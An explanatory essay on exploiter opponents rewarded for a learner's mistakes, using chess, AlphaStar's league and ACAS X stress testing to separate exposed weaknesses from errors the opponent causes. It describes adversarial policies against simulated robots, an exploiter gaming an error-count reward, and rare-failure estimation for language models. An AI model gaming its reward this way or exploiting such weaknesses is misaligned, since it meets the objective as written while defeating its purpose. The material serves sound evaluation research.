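# Telling an exposed weakness from a manufactured mistake when an opponent is trained to find a learner's errors

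## Opponents rewarded for a learner's mistakes

Most programs that learn to play games are rewarded for winning. A designer can instead reward a program for the mistakes the other player makes. Researchers train opponents this way to find flaws that ordinary practice games miss, much as chess coaches steer a pupil into the kind of position the pupil handles worst. Such an opponent can earn its reward by bringing out errors the other player was already prone to, or by causing errors the other player would not otherwise have made. A coach wants to find the existing errors and has little use for the caused ones, but both look the same on the scoresheet.

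The *learner* is the human player or artificial agent whose errors the opponent is rewarded for finding. An *exploiter* is an opponent trained against one particular learner to profit from its errors. It is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which it plays many games, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards play that brought higher rewards.

### What counts as an error

An *error* is a move that lowers the learner's expected result, compared with the best available move, by more than a set margin. Chess suits this definition because chess engines, programs that play far better than any human, can supply the comparison. The engine Stockfish scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the chess site Lichess turns that score into a chance of winning with a formula based on real games:

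Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

A level position gives 50%. A move that loses 300 centipawns from there leaves about 25%, a drop of 25 points. Losing the same 300 centipawns from a lead of 900 takes the player from about 96% to 90%, a drop of only about 6 points. With a margin of 10 points, only the first move counts as an error. From a level position, that margin equals a little over one pawn.

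A chess move is commonly called a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the paper behind the Maia programs that predict human chess moves, uses this threshold, and Jiao, Eilender and colleagues use nearly the same one in *Playing Dumb* (2026). *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) instead counts any move that worsens the outcome under perfect play as a blunder, but this works only where perfect play is known.

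None of these measures shows why the move went wrong. Stockfish cannot measure how hard the right move was to find, as Lichess points out. *Assessing Human Error* relates the rate of blunders to the difficulty of the position, the skill of the player and the time available. An opponent has some control over the difficulty and the time.

### Exposed weaknesses and manufactured mistakes

An *exposed weakness* is an error that comes from a disposition the learner had before the opponent acted on it. A *manufactured mistake* is an error that exists only because the opponent altered the learner's state, learning or information. Because the two differ in cause, telling them apart requires asking how often the learner, as it was before the match and under its usual conditions, would go wrong in the same position.

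Some evidence suggests that players have dispositions of this kind. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) adapted a Maia model to individual players and compared it with the general model for players rated around 1900. Outside the openings, the personal models had a perplexity of 1.95, against 2.15 for the general model (perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely moves the model is choosing between, so lower is better). The personal models predicted every type of decision better, including very large mistakes. The gap is modest and is an average over all moves, good and bad. Still, some of a player's mistakes seem characteristic enough to predict from earlier games.

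A learner can be prone to a mistake even when it has the knowledge to avoid it. Jiao and colleagues studied Maia-2, a single model that imitates players of different ratings, on more than a million positions where it blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the model's internal states. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed between rating settings. Retraining only the model's last layer then raised its share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. The relevant information was already present but had too little influence on the move. Maia-2 only simulates human players, who may differ, but the result counts against treating a learner's knowledge of how to avoid a mistake as proof that its opponent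 manufactured the mistake.

A single error also can't always be labeled an exposed weakness or a manufactured mistake. Suppose a learner goes wrong in some position 10% of the time under ordinary conditions, and 70% of the time after an opponent has worn it down. About one in seven of the errors in the second case would have happened anyway. The moves themselves don't show which ones, but the difference between the two error rates can be measured.

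### AlphaStar's league

The best-known exploiters come from AlphaStar, a program that reached Grandmaster, the top rank in the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that its developers wanted exploiters because a program that practises only against itself can lose the ability to beat its earlier versions, and may cycle between strategies as in rock-paper-scissors. "Playing to win is insufficient", DeepMind wrote. It compared exploiters to friends who practise particular strategies against a human player at his request. The friends try to expose his flaws rather than beat everyone.

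*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a league that trained twelve agents at once: three main agents (one for each of the game's races), three main exploiters and six league exploiters. A main exploiter plays against the current main agents, and if it wins fewer than one game in five, it spends part of its time playing their earlier versions. Once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reaches a time limit, the system saves a fixed copy of it in the pool of opponents and resets the exploiter to its starting point, an agent trained to imitate human play. The main agents then keep playing the saved copy until they learn to beat it. League exploiters follow a similar cycle against the whole pool, searching for strategies that no member can beat.

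In a smaller trial, main agents trained alone reached an internal rating of 1540. The rating was 1693 with main exploiters added and 1824 with league exploiters as well. Other groups also used the design. For example, *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) trained one exploiter to probe the main agent's defence and another to probe its attack.

However, AlphaStar rewarded its exploiters for match results, not for a learner's mistakes. Like every other agent in the league, they received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They differed from the main agents in which opponents they played, when the system saved them and how often it reset them.

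It is also hard to say how thoroughly AlphaStar's exploiters searched for flaws. The main exploiters did worse as training went on, while the main agents did better against opponents held out from training, and Vinyals and colleagues took both trends as a sign of growing robustness. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a later StarCraft league with 452 exploiters among its 583 saved agents, concluded from the same decline that AlphaStar's exploiters could rarely keep up and that the computing power should have been used elsewhere. Both readings may be right, since exploiters could stop finding flaws because none are left or because they lack the skill to find more. AlphaStar's online matches against humans do not settle the question because, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, they did not directly measure how exploitable the program was under repeated play.

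### Three things to pay an opponent for

Under a *reward for winning*, the exploiter benefits from the learner's mistakes only when they help decide the game. That is often enough to make a program seek them out. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a neural network that reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans online. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that it tended to set opponents difficult decisions, even with moves that were not objectively correct. In one game it made a sacrifice that was unjustified according to Stockfish, and the opponent blundered six moves later.

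Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, moved one step towards paying for the target's difficulties. Their exploiter receives the game result plus an extra term at every step before the end:

reward = game reward − α × γ × (the target's own estimate of its best next move)

Here α sets the weight of the extra term and γ is the usual discount on later rewards. The exploiter earns more whenever the target's estimate of its own prospects falls, so it does not have to wait for the final result to learn which moves worked, and this made training much faster. But in Connect 4, an exploiter that gave the estimate full weight and ignored later rewards learned nothing and scored about −0.75 on a scale from −1 to +1. The designers also shifted the extra term so that it could never be positive, because an exploiter might otherwise loop forever to keep collecting it.

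A *reward for errors* gives the exploiter credit for each error the learner makes, whoever wins. This provides more feedback than one result per game, and an exploiter too weak to beat the learner can still earn reward. It has a loophole much like the one that Bairamian's group closed. A learner in a hopeless position has few winning chances left to lose, so an exploiter that is winning easily could give up its advantage to let the learner regain some and lose them again.

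A *reward for improvement* depends on how much better the learner plays afterwards, preferably against other opponents. Of the three rewards, this is the closest to a teacher's goal. *AI as a Sparring Partner* (2026) defines a sparring partner as one that mixes cooperation with competition and challenges its user neither too much nor too little. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that when teaching, it may be better not to play the optimal move. Making a learner fail is a poor substitute for improving the learner's play. *Tool-R0* (2026) trained one language model to set tasks for another, with a reward based on how difficult the solver found them, and acknowledges that difficulty may be only loosely related to what the solver can learn.

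Improvement is harder to measure than error, but it can be measured. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) used records of online chess and found that players who analysed their losses against computer opponents later played more accurately against humans, while analysing wins did not have this effect. The paper equates the gain from analysing one loss with a standard deviation in rating, which seems very large. Players also chose whether to analyse their games, and the gain was associated with analysing a loss, not with losing alone. An exploiter rewarded for the learner's later improvement would have to wait many games for its reward and would then learn little about which of its moves had helped.

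### Why a count of errors pays for both kinds

Let e(s, c, k) be the probability that the learner errs in position s, when it is in temporary condition c (its remaining time, its mood, what it remembers of the opponent) and has learned habits k. If the exploiter earns one point per error, its expected reward for a game is the sum over the learner's moves:

e(s₁, c₁, k₁) + e(s₂, c₂, k₂) + …

This sum does not include the error rate the learner would have had if the exploiter had left c and k alone. If the exploiter finds a position that the learner misplays 60% of the time, it earns 0.6 points. If it instead takes a position the learner misplays 10% of the time and wears the learner down until the rate is 70%, it earns 0.7 points, of which only 0.1 reflects the learner's original error rate. The exploiter gets the same reward for causing an error as for revealing one, so training will favour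 whichever is easier.

An exploiter can do this without intending to cheat. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, and in many of them a system met its objective as written but didn't achieve its purpose. An exploiter that raises the error count by confusing its learner would be a similar case.

### Four ways to raise the count

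The exploiter can change the positions the learner faces, the learner's condition or the learner's habits. Positions count as two routes, because some arise in ordinary games and others almost never do. Each of the four routes has an invented chess example.

The simplest way for an exploiter to draw out mistakes is *steering*, which means bringing about positions the learner already plays badly, without changing how badly it plays them. Suppose the learner often mishandles endings with a rook and three pawns against a rook and four, which careful defence should draw. The exploiter trades pieces until such an ending appears, and the learner puts its rook on a passive square and can no longer hold the draw. Professional chess players do much the same. The masters consulted for *Amortized Planning* said that opening preparation now concentrates on finding second-best moves that set opponents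 difficult problems.

An exploiter can also create positions that do not normally arise. In the chess case, it promotes pawns to knights when queens would win at once and moves its king to the middle of the board, reaching a legal position that only a deliberate attacker would create. The learner blunders because it has never seen anything similar. Trained opponents have behaved like this in practice. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, describe earlier work with simulated robots in which an opponent trained to block the way instead fell over and curled into a ball. This would be a weak strategy against most agents, but it destabilised the one it had trained against. A later attack on the Go program KataGo also relied on play that would fail against ordinary opponents. Taken literally, the definitions make the chess blunder an exposed weakness,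 because the exploiter changed nothing about the learner. Yet the blunder lies far outside the learner's *normal play*, the distribution of positions and conditions in the games it ordinarily plays or is being prepared for, and a human learner might never need the lesson.

The exploiter can use the clock to change the learner's temporary state. It answers instantly and keeps the position complicated until the learner has fifteen seconds left. The learner then overlooks a knight fork that it would normally see at a glance, and loses a rook. The time shortage is an *induced state*, a temporary condition that the opponent caused in the learner. Anger and a misleading memory are other examples. Raising the learner's error rate in a given position above its usual level there is called *alteration*. But pressure is also a normal part of chess. Lichess notes that stronger players tend to put more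 tactical pressure on their opponents, which can provoke inaccurate play on both sides.

The slowest way for an exploiter to manufacture a mistake is to train the learner to make it. Over thirty games, the exploiter could, for example, lose on purpose whenever the learner sends its queen out early to take a particular pawn. Once the learner relies on the capture, the exploiter starts punishing it and is rewarded for an error in every game. Researchers call this technique *opponent shaping*, which means choosing moves partly for their effect on what the other player learns. It cannot work on a target that has stopped learning, such as the fixed main agent that Bairamian and colleagues train their exploiter against. A human learner keeps learning, so they can be shaped this way, and they will take the bad opening into games against other people, where it looks like any other weakness of their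 own.

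## Would the error occur in the learner's normal play?

The simplest evidence that a learner already had a weakness is that the same errors turn up in its ordinary games. A designer can check this by comparing the learner's errors in games played without the exploiter with its errors in games against it. The exploiter can raise the total by steering the learner into different positions or by altering its play so that it does worse in the same positions, so the designer needs to know how much of the increase came from each.

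### Splitting the excess

Let d(s) be the average number of times per game that the learner has to move in position s, and let e(s) be the share of those occasions on which it errs. Summing over all positions gives

errors per game = Σ d(s) × e(s)

Write N for normal play and X for games against the exploiter. The excess, meaning the errors per game against the exploiter minus the errors per game in normal play, then splits into two sums:

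steering = Σ [d_X(s) − d_N(s)] × e_N(s)

alteration = Σ d_X(s) × [e_X(s) − e_N(s)]

The steering sum changes how often each position arises but keeps the learner's usual error rates. The alteration sum uses the positions that arose against the exploiter and changes only the error rates.

Suppose a learner has trouble with one type of rook ending, and the exploiter both aims for that ending and leaves the learner little time to play it.

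| | Normal games | Games against the exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Games that reach the ending | 4% | 80% |
| Chance that the learner misplays it | 30% | 60% |
| Errors per game | 0.012 | 0.48 |

Of the excess 0.468 errors per game, steering accounts for (0.80 − 0.04) × 0.30 = 0.228 and alteration for 0.80 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.24. So about half comes from finding the ending and half from the shortage of time.

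These shares depend on the order of the calculation. Valuing the extra rook endings at the 60% error rate would raise steering to 0.456 and leave only 0.012 for alteration. The results differ because 0.228 errors per game needed both the unusual number of rook endings and the shortage of time. Counting these errors as alteration is a choice, and the less favorable one for the exploiter, but it fits the definition of a manufactured mistake because the learner would have avoided them in its usual condition, even in a rook ending.

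Demographers have long used splits of this kind. Evelyn Kitagawa published one in 1955, and *Decomposing mental health inequities* uses a later, related method to separate differential exposure (some groups meet harmful conditions more often) from differential vulnerability (the same conditions affect some groups more). In machine learning, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a model's loss of accuracy in the same order as the chess example, first the part due to the new mix of cases and then the part due to the new error rates. It then looks for subgroups with large losses, which would be useful here too, because an exploiter could make a learner more careful in some positions and more careless in others, and the average would hide both effects.

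A weakness can have a large steering term and still matter little in ordinary games. The learner in the example makes this error about once in 83 normal games, though the exploiter draws it out in nearly half of their games.

### Estimating the terms from games

We can measure d_X and e_X directly from the exploiter's games. The normal error rate e_N is harder to measure, because the relevant positions may be rare in normal play. Measuring a 30% error rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 visits to the position. If the ending arises in 4% of normal games, that requires about 2,000 games.

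For human players, large databases can help estimate how often an error occurs in normal play. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* drew on about 200 million online amateur games and kept the positions with six pieces or fewer. The most common of these occurred thousands of times each, which was enough to measure an error rate for one exact position. Positions from the middle of a game rarely repeat, so a designer has to group similar ones. One way is to group them by *blunder potential*, the share of legal moves that are blunders. In that study, players rated 1200 blundered less often than players rated 1800 who faced positions with a blunder potential 0.2 higher. An exploiter can therefore raise the error count substantially just by steering the learner into positions with a higher blunder potential.

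An artificial learner is easier to measure than a human one. The designer can save a version before the match, called a *frozen copy*, place it in the rook ending with plenty of time, and have it play the ending a few hundred times. A coach can also set up a position for a human pupil, but the pupil then knows there is something to find and may play more carefully than usual.

If neither method is practical, the designer can reweight the normal games so that their mix of positions matches the exploiter's. Each position's weight is its *density ratio*, d_X(s) / d_N(s), which is how many times as often it arises against the exploiter as in normal play. The designer can estimate this ratio directly by training a classifier on equal numbers of normal and exploiter games to predict which set a position came from. If the classifier gives probability p for the exploiter's games, the density ratio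 is p / (1 − p). For the rook ending, p should be about 95%, which gives a ratio of about 20.

Each error in that ending in a normal game then counts 20 times, which raises the rate from 0.012 errors per game to 0.24. The learner would make errors at this rate if it met the exploiter's positions in its usual condition. Subtracting the original 0.012 from 0.24 gives a steering term of 0.228, and subtracting 0.24 from 0.48 gives an alteration term of 0.24.

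Only about 40 of 1,000 normal games contain the ending, and those 40 determine almost the whole estimate, which limits its reliability. Reweighting whole games would be worse, because the ratios for successive moves multiply. If each of twenty exploiter moves is twice as likely as in normal play, the whole game gets a weight of about a million.

Where a position never arises in normal play, there is nothing to reweight. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, dealt with this problem for prediction models by comparing error rates only on a shared distribution, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both sets of data. With p(s) and q(s) as the frequencies in the old and new data, the shared distribution is proportional to

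p(s) × q(s) / [p(s) + q(s)]

Their method splits a fall in performance into three parts. In chess, the first comes from difficult but familiar positions arising more often, the second from worse play in familiar positions, and the third from poor play in positions that the learner seldom or never meets. Rook endings that the learner sometimes reaches would contribute to the first part, and a board full of needlessly promoted knights would contribute to the third.

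Cai and colleagues warn that the line between the two parts about positions can be somewhat arbitrary. The part for unfamiliar positions also uses error rates from the new data, here the exploiter's games. If the exploiter both tires the learner and leads it into unfamiliar positions, the effect of tiredness in those positions is counted as an effect of the change in position. The designer can separate the two effects by placing a frozen copy of the learner in the unfamiliar position without tiring it first.

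### Is the clock part of the position?

The split between steering and alteration also depends on what the designer includes in s, the description of a position. In the rook example, s covered only the pieces on the board, so the shortage of time appeared as a higher error rate. Suppose instead that s also includes the time remaining, and that the learner is short of time in a fifth of its normal rook endings. It misplays 60% of those and 22.5% of the others, which averages to the same 30%. The exploiter has then led the learner more often into rook endings with little time left, which the learner misplays 60% of the time even in normal play. All 0.468 of the excess becomes steering, and alteration falls from 0.24 to zero.

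Cai and colleagues created a similar effect on purpose. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job, and left out education. The model was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed much of the drop to a changed relationship between a person's characteristics and employment. When they added education and retrained the model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The apparent change in the relationship was largely due to a difference in education between the two populations, which the original data had omitted.

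The same can happen to an exploiter that has altered nothing. Rook endings differ in difficulty, and an exploiter may learn to reach the hardest ones. If the designer puts all rook endings in one group, the learner seems to play them unusually badly, and the split shows alteration. A measured alteration term is therefore best read as an upper limit until the designer has checked for differences that the grouping missed.

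A description can also be too detailed. If s includes the clock, the learner's mood and everything the opponent did earlier, every situation is unique and the error rate within it cannot change. A workable compromise is to describe the board in detail, treat time and mood as conditions, and ask separately whether those conditions are common in normal play. In *Assessing Human Error*, the blunder rate in online games with three minutes per player was almost flat until about ten seconds remained, then rose sharply. An exploiter that leaves its learner forty seconds instead of ninety has therefore probably changed the blunder rate very little.

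### Searching for the likeliest path to a failure

Engineers who test safety systems face a similar problem. A simulator with unrestricted control over the surrounding traffic can always make a simulated car crash, for example by having an oncoming car swerve at the last moment. Such a crash reveals little about the driving system. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

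Their method trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose the disturbances in a simulation, such as the wind or the behaviour of other vehicles. It needs a model that gives the probability p(x | s) of each disturbance x in state s. The agent's reward is

- log p(x | s) at every step before the end
- a fixed bonus if the simulation ends in a failure
- minus the "miss distance" if it ends without one, where the miss distance measures how close the system came to failing

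Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so with a large enough bonus the agent first looks for a failure and then for the most likely way of reaching it. In chess, the disturbances would be the opponent's moves, and p would be the probability that an ordinary opponent plays them. A move that ordinary opponents choose half the time would reduce the exploiter's reward by about 0.7 points, and a move they choose once in a thousand games would reduce it by about 6.9. Promoting a row of pawns to knights would soon reduce the reward too much to be worthwhile.

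Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Their model of normal flight came from radar records of the whole United States airspace. They searched 100 simulated meetings of two aircraft and found a near-collision (less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18 of them. They drew the starting positions from a distribution of meetings already likely to end badly, so 18% is not the risk of an ordinary flight. For the other 82 meetings, they could not tell whether the system was safe or the search had missed a failure.

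Some of the failures also show how much the method depends on its model of normal behaviour. In several, a pilot initially manoeuvred against the system's instruction, because the simulated pilot always kept to the intended course for five seconds before responding, and that course could go the wrong way. Lee and colleagues note that pilots do not normally fly like this. A chess exploiter trained in this way would depend just as much on its model of ordinary opponents.

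A likely path to an error is good evidence that the error could occur in normal play, but the path's probability is not how often the error occurs. Suppose one error can be reached by a single path with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another by 500 separate paths with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each. The search would rank the first error higher, although the second is fifty times as common.

### An opponent that never stands up

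The best-known case of errors that do not occur in normal play comes from *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), the earlier work behind the opponent that curled into a ball. The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained for at least 680 million time steps against past versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning.

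In one of the games, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. The newly trained blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, the runner fell over without being touched, and the blocker won 86% of games. A normal blocker, trained together with the runner, won 47%.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then won 99% of games against the fallen blocker. The normal blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%, as one would expect against a runner that can't see its opponent. So the fallen blocker had been winning because of what the runner saw, not because it played well or physically obstructed the runner.

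The runner's weakness concerned particular postures, and it took training to find them. A blocker that moved at random and one that did not move each won less than 1% of games, so not every strange sight confused the runner. In a soccer game from the same set, random and motionless opponents won 30% to 50% of games, so some victims were much easier to confuse.

The runner's network had no memory and stopped learning before the match, so its chance of making a given movement depended only on what it observed at that moment. If the description of a position includes the blocker's posture, alteration is impossible and the whole excess is steering into positions that normal play does not contain. If the description covers only the runner's own body and its distance from the line, the alteration term for the same games is huge. The fuller description is better because the runner observes the posture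 and acts on it. As with the needlessly promoted knights, the blocker exposed a weakness that the runner already had, but that weakness would not make the runner lose games against blockers who stay on their feet.

### Which games count as normal

Every number so far depends on a choice of baseline games. For a human chess player, the baseline could be last year's online games, all games by players with a similar rating, or the kind of games expected at their next tournament. These can differ a lot. Someone who plays three-minute games online while preparing for a slow tournament will make many online errors that are a poor guide to their tournament play. For a related reason, *Assessing Human Error* limited its analysis of time to three-minute games, to keep differences in game length from affecting the results.

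If the purpose is to prepare the learner for future games, those games are the better baseline, and a designer can approximate them with recent games by likely opponents. Records of the learner's own games are easier to obtain but may understate its weaknesses, especially if it is an artificial agent that has mostly played against itself. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* points out that developers usually train and test such agents in the same environment, and quotes Gleave's complaint that the agents are not evaluated comprehensively enough.

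A baseline with too few opponents can also make ordinary play look abnormal. Gleave and colleagues recorded the activity inside a victim's network while it played one normal opponent, then measured how typical its activity was against other opponents. In most of the games, other normal opponents produced activity almost as typical as the original one did. In the humanoid sumo game, they produced activity as unusual as an opponent moving at random did. A detector built from games against a single sumo opponent would have flagged games against other competent opponents as abnormal.

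### Positions the learner avoids

People often know what they are bad at and may avoid it. A chess player who dreads rook endings may refuse to trade the last pieces, or accept a slightly worse position to keep the queens on. Rook endings then become rare in that player's games because the player is weak at them, so a test based on frequency wrongly treats the weakness as unimportant.

The error count may miss the harm done by avoiding rook endings. If each refusal to trade lowers the player's winning chances by 4 percentage points and the margin for an error is 10 points, no single refusal counts as an error, but a few together do as much damage as a blunder. An exploiter that forces the rook ending exposes a weakness that the player's own games would hardly show.

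One remedy is to take the frequency from similar players. If others with the same rating reach the ending in 12% of their games and this learner in only 4%, the learner is probably avoiding it (or plays openings that seldom lead to it). At 12%, the learner would make 0.036 of these errors per game, three times the current rate. The higher rate is a fairer estimate of the harm the weakness would do if the learner stopped avoiding the ending.

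The error rate itself is harder to correct, because the few rook endings that the learner did enter may be the easy ones or the ones it could not avoid. Cai and colleagues compared two sets of training data with gaps of different sizes, though they did not study avoidance. In one set, young people were overrepresented, and reweighting the existing data raised the model's accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. In the other, everyone was 25 or younger. The method indicated that new data was needed, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. A learner that sometimes enters rook endings resembles the first case, and reweighting its games may be enough. If it never enters them, someone has to put it in a rook ending and observe how it plays.

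### Rare but serious errors

Frequency is also a poor guide when an error is rare and its consequences are severe. If an error never appears in 2,000 normal games, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670 games (at the usual 95% confidence level). That rate hardly matters for a chess player, who can lose at most one game to each error, but it would be intolerable as the failure rate of an aircraft warning system.

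Developers of language models face this problem on a much larger scale. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the example of a dangerous kind of prompt that would probably be missing from a million test prompts but appear about a hundred times among ten billion prompts in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates such risks by measuring how likely each test prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolating how the highest of these probabilities grow as the test set gets larger. A designer could do the same with the positions in which a chess learner is most likely to make a disastrous move. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* warns that forecasts tend to be too low when the test set contains no examples of a rare kind of input, and an exploiter is most useful for finding inputs of that kind.

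*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding a failure and measuring its frequency are separate tasks. Ordinary sampling needs about a million runs, on average, to see a one-in-a-million event once. The researchers instead use *importance sampling*. They modify a language model so that it fails more often, collect failures from the modified version, and weight each one by how much less likely it was under the original. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The estimates were still rough. On the smaller of the two models tested, 95% of repeated runs had errors of up to about a factor of 16. Both models were small by current standards.

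An exploiter's games could serve as the modified sample, since they contain many more errors than normal games. But the weights correct only for how often positions arise. In the rook example, dividing the 0.48 errors per game by the density ratio of 20 gives 0.024, double the true normal rate of 0.012, because the learner was short of time. The estimate can also be too low. Yang and colleagues warn that a search may settle on a few easily found failures and miss others that are common under the original model. An exploiter that already wins through one rook ending may gain little from finding another.

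If a learner's mistakes could be very serious, it makes sense to multiply each error's frequency by its severity before deciding it is too rare to matter. This calculation still assumes that opponents in normal play don't deliberately look for the rare positions, as an attacker would.

### A baseline that moves

An old baseline becomes inaccurate as the learner improves. Suppose that after some weeks the learner misplays the rook ending only 10% of the time under normal conditions, while the exploiter still reaches it in 80% of games and draws an error in 30% of those games. The exploiter seems to have altered nothing if we use the original baseline of 30%, but with the current baseline, alteration accounts for 0.80 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.16 errors per game.

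Training against an exploiter can also make normal play worse. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the fallen blocker alone, that blocker's win rate dropped to around 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against the normal blocker. Mixing both opponents in training worked better, though the normal blocker still won 57% of its games, about nine percentage points more than before the retraining. A runner that only meets normal blockers would therefore have been better off without it. A newly trained blocker then beat the retrained runner by lying on the ground and tripping it.

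The designer needs the frozen copy as well as an up-to-date baseline to reveal such damage, because the up-to-date baseline would already include the runner's worse play. Lee and colleagues describe an automatic way to compare two versions, which they call differential stress testing. It runs both versions in parallel simulations with the same source of random events, and rewards the search for finding likely situations in which one fails and the other does not. They used it to compare ACAS X with the older system it was to replace. The designer could use the same search to look for situations in which the trained learner fails and the frozen copy does not, which would be errors the learner has picked up since training began.

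Human players have no frozen copy. Someone who plays forty games a week would need almost a year to supply the 2,000 games the rook ending required, and their play would change in that time. A model fitted to the player's earlier games, like the personal versions of Maia, could stand in for the missing copy, although it would be least reliable in positions the player seldom reached. The designer has to fit it to games from before the player faced the exploiter, or a bad habit picked up from the exploiter will be part of the baseline and look like the player's own.

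## Does the error recur against other opponents?

A player who mishandles rook endings should mishandle them against anyone. If the errors stop against other opponents, the exploiter may have been causing them. A designer can check this with an *opponent panel*, a varied set of opponents held out from training. For a chess player, the panel might include club players with different styles, Maia models at several ratings, and an engine limited to about the learner's strength.

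The designer can run the test in two ways. In a *replay*, the learner returns to the position where it went wrong, and a panel member takes over the exploiter's pieces. In *fresh games*, panel members play the learner from the first move, and the designer counts how often the same kind of error occurs. A replay needs far fewer games, but only fresh games show whether other opponents would ever reach the position.

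In a replay, the designer should restore the pieces but give the learner its usual amount of time. If the designer also restores a clock that the exploiter had run down, the learner will make the error against every panel member, and the exploiter will seem not to have caused it.

Replays also need a control, because some errors disappear by chance. Suppose a learner has a 10% chance of erring in each of 1,000 positions, against any opponent. It makes about 100 errors against the exploiter, and if the designer replays only those 100 positions against the panel, the learner errs in about 10 of them. Most of the other 90 errors would also disappear in a replay against the exploiter, so their absence against the panel doesn't show that they depended on the exploiter. The designer should replay the same positions against both and compare the error rates. With human learners, similar positions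 are better, because people remember the ones that lost them a game.

### A table of learners and opponents

Even with a panel, the designer needs results from other learners to tell whether the exploiter is just a difficult opponent for everybody. This table gives invented figures for the share of games in which each learner makes a serious blunder. The exploiter trained only against learner A.

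| | Opponent 1 | Opponent 2 | Opponent 3 | Panel average | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 30% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 65% |
| Learner B | 20% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| Learner C | 25% | 15% | 20% | 20% | 30% |

A simple model splits each learner's error rate into four parts:

error rate of learner i against opponent j = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + gᵢⱼ

- μ is the average over all learners and panel opponents, here 20%.
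- aᵢ is how much more error-prone learner i is than the average learner. For A, it is 5 points.
- bⱼ is how many more errors opponent j draws from learners in general. Judging by B and C, it is 10 points for the exploiter.
- gᵢⱼ is whatever remains, and belongs to this pair of players alone. For A and the exploiter, it is 30 points.

Of A's 65%, only 25 points recur against the panel. The 30 points tied to the pair don't prove that the exploiter manufactured a mistake, because an exploiter that found a weakness peculiar to A and steered every game towards it would produce the same number. The designer can use replays to tell which happened.

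Researchers who train game-playing programs already make tables like this, usually of wins. *FightLadder* (2024), a test platform for programs that play fighting games such as Street Fighter, trained a league modelled on AlphaStar's and recorded how often each program beat each of the others. At one stage, an exploiter beat every saved earlier version of its target with high probability, while the target's current version beat that exploiter and nearly every other program. An average over the league would have hidden this difference between the target's versions.

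The panel average is itself only an estimate. Let p be the learner's average error rate, and let τ be the standard deviation of its true error rate from one opponent to another. If the designer picks m opponents at random and has each play n games, then approximately

variance of the panel average = τ² / m + p(1 − p) / (m × n)

More games against the same opponents reduce only the second term. If p = 25% and τ = 10 percentage points, the standard error for 300 games is about 6 points when they are split evenly among three opponents and about 3 points when they are split among thirty. A designer with a fixed number of games should therefore spread them over many opponents.

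### How many games it takes

The number of games needed depends mostly on the size of the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the designer needs about

games on each side = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Error rate against the panel | Error rate against the exploiter | Games on each side |
|---|---|---|
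| 25% | 65% | 20 |
| 25% | 35% | 325 |
| 25% | 30% | 1,250 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of games needed. An artificial learner can play thousands overnight, but a person who plays forty games a week would need about four months for the second row. The formula doesn't account for differences between panel members, so the actual numbers are higher.

A designer who tests many kinds of error at once will get false alarms. Among fifty kinds that are equally common against the panel and the exploiter, two or three will appear to differ by chance at the 5% level. Retesting only the flagged kinds on a new set of games should remove most of the false alarms.

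### Recurrence is different from transfer

An error *recurs* if the same learner makes it against other opponents, while an attack *transfers* if the same opponent can use it against other learners. People often use "transfer" for both. In the table, comparing cells along a row shows whether an error recurs, and comparing cells down a column shows whether an attack transfers.

Recurrence against other opponents is evidence about where a learner's error comes from, while transfer of an attack to other learners shows how many of them share the error. Transfer is useful for checking whether a whole family of programs has the same flaw. An attack may fail to transfer because only one learner has the weakness, and an exploiter is meant to find such weaknesses. An attack can also transfer perfectly while causing every error itself. For example, almost any human player will blunder more after being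 made to play for five hours without a break.

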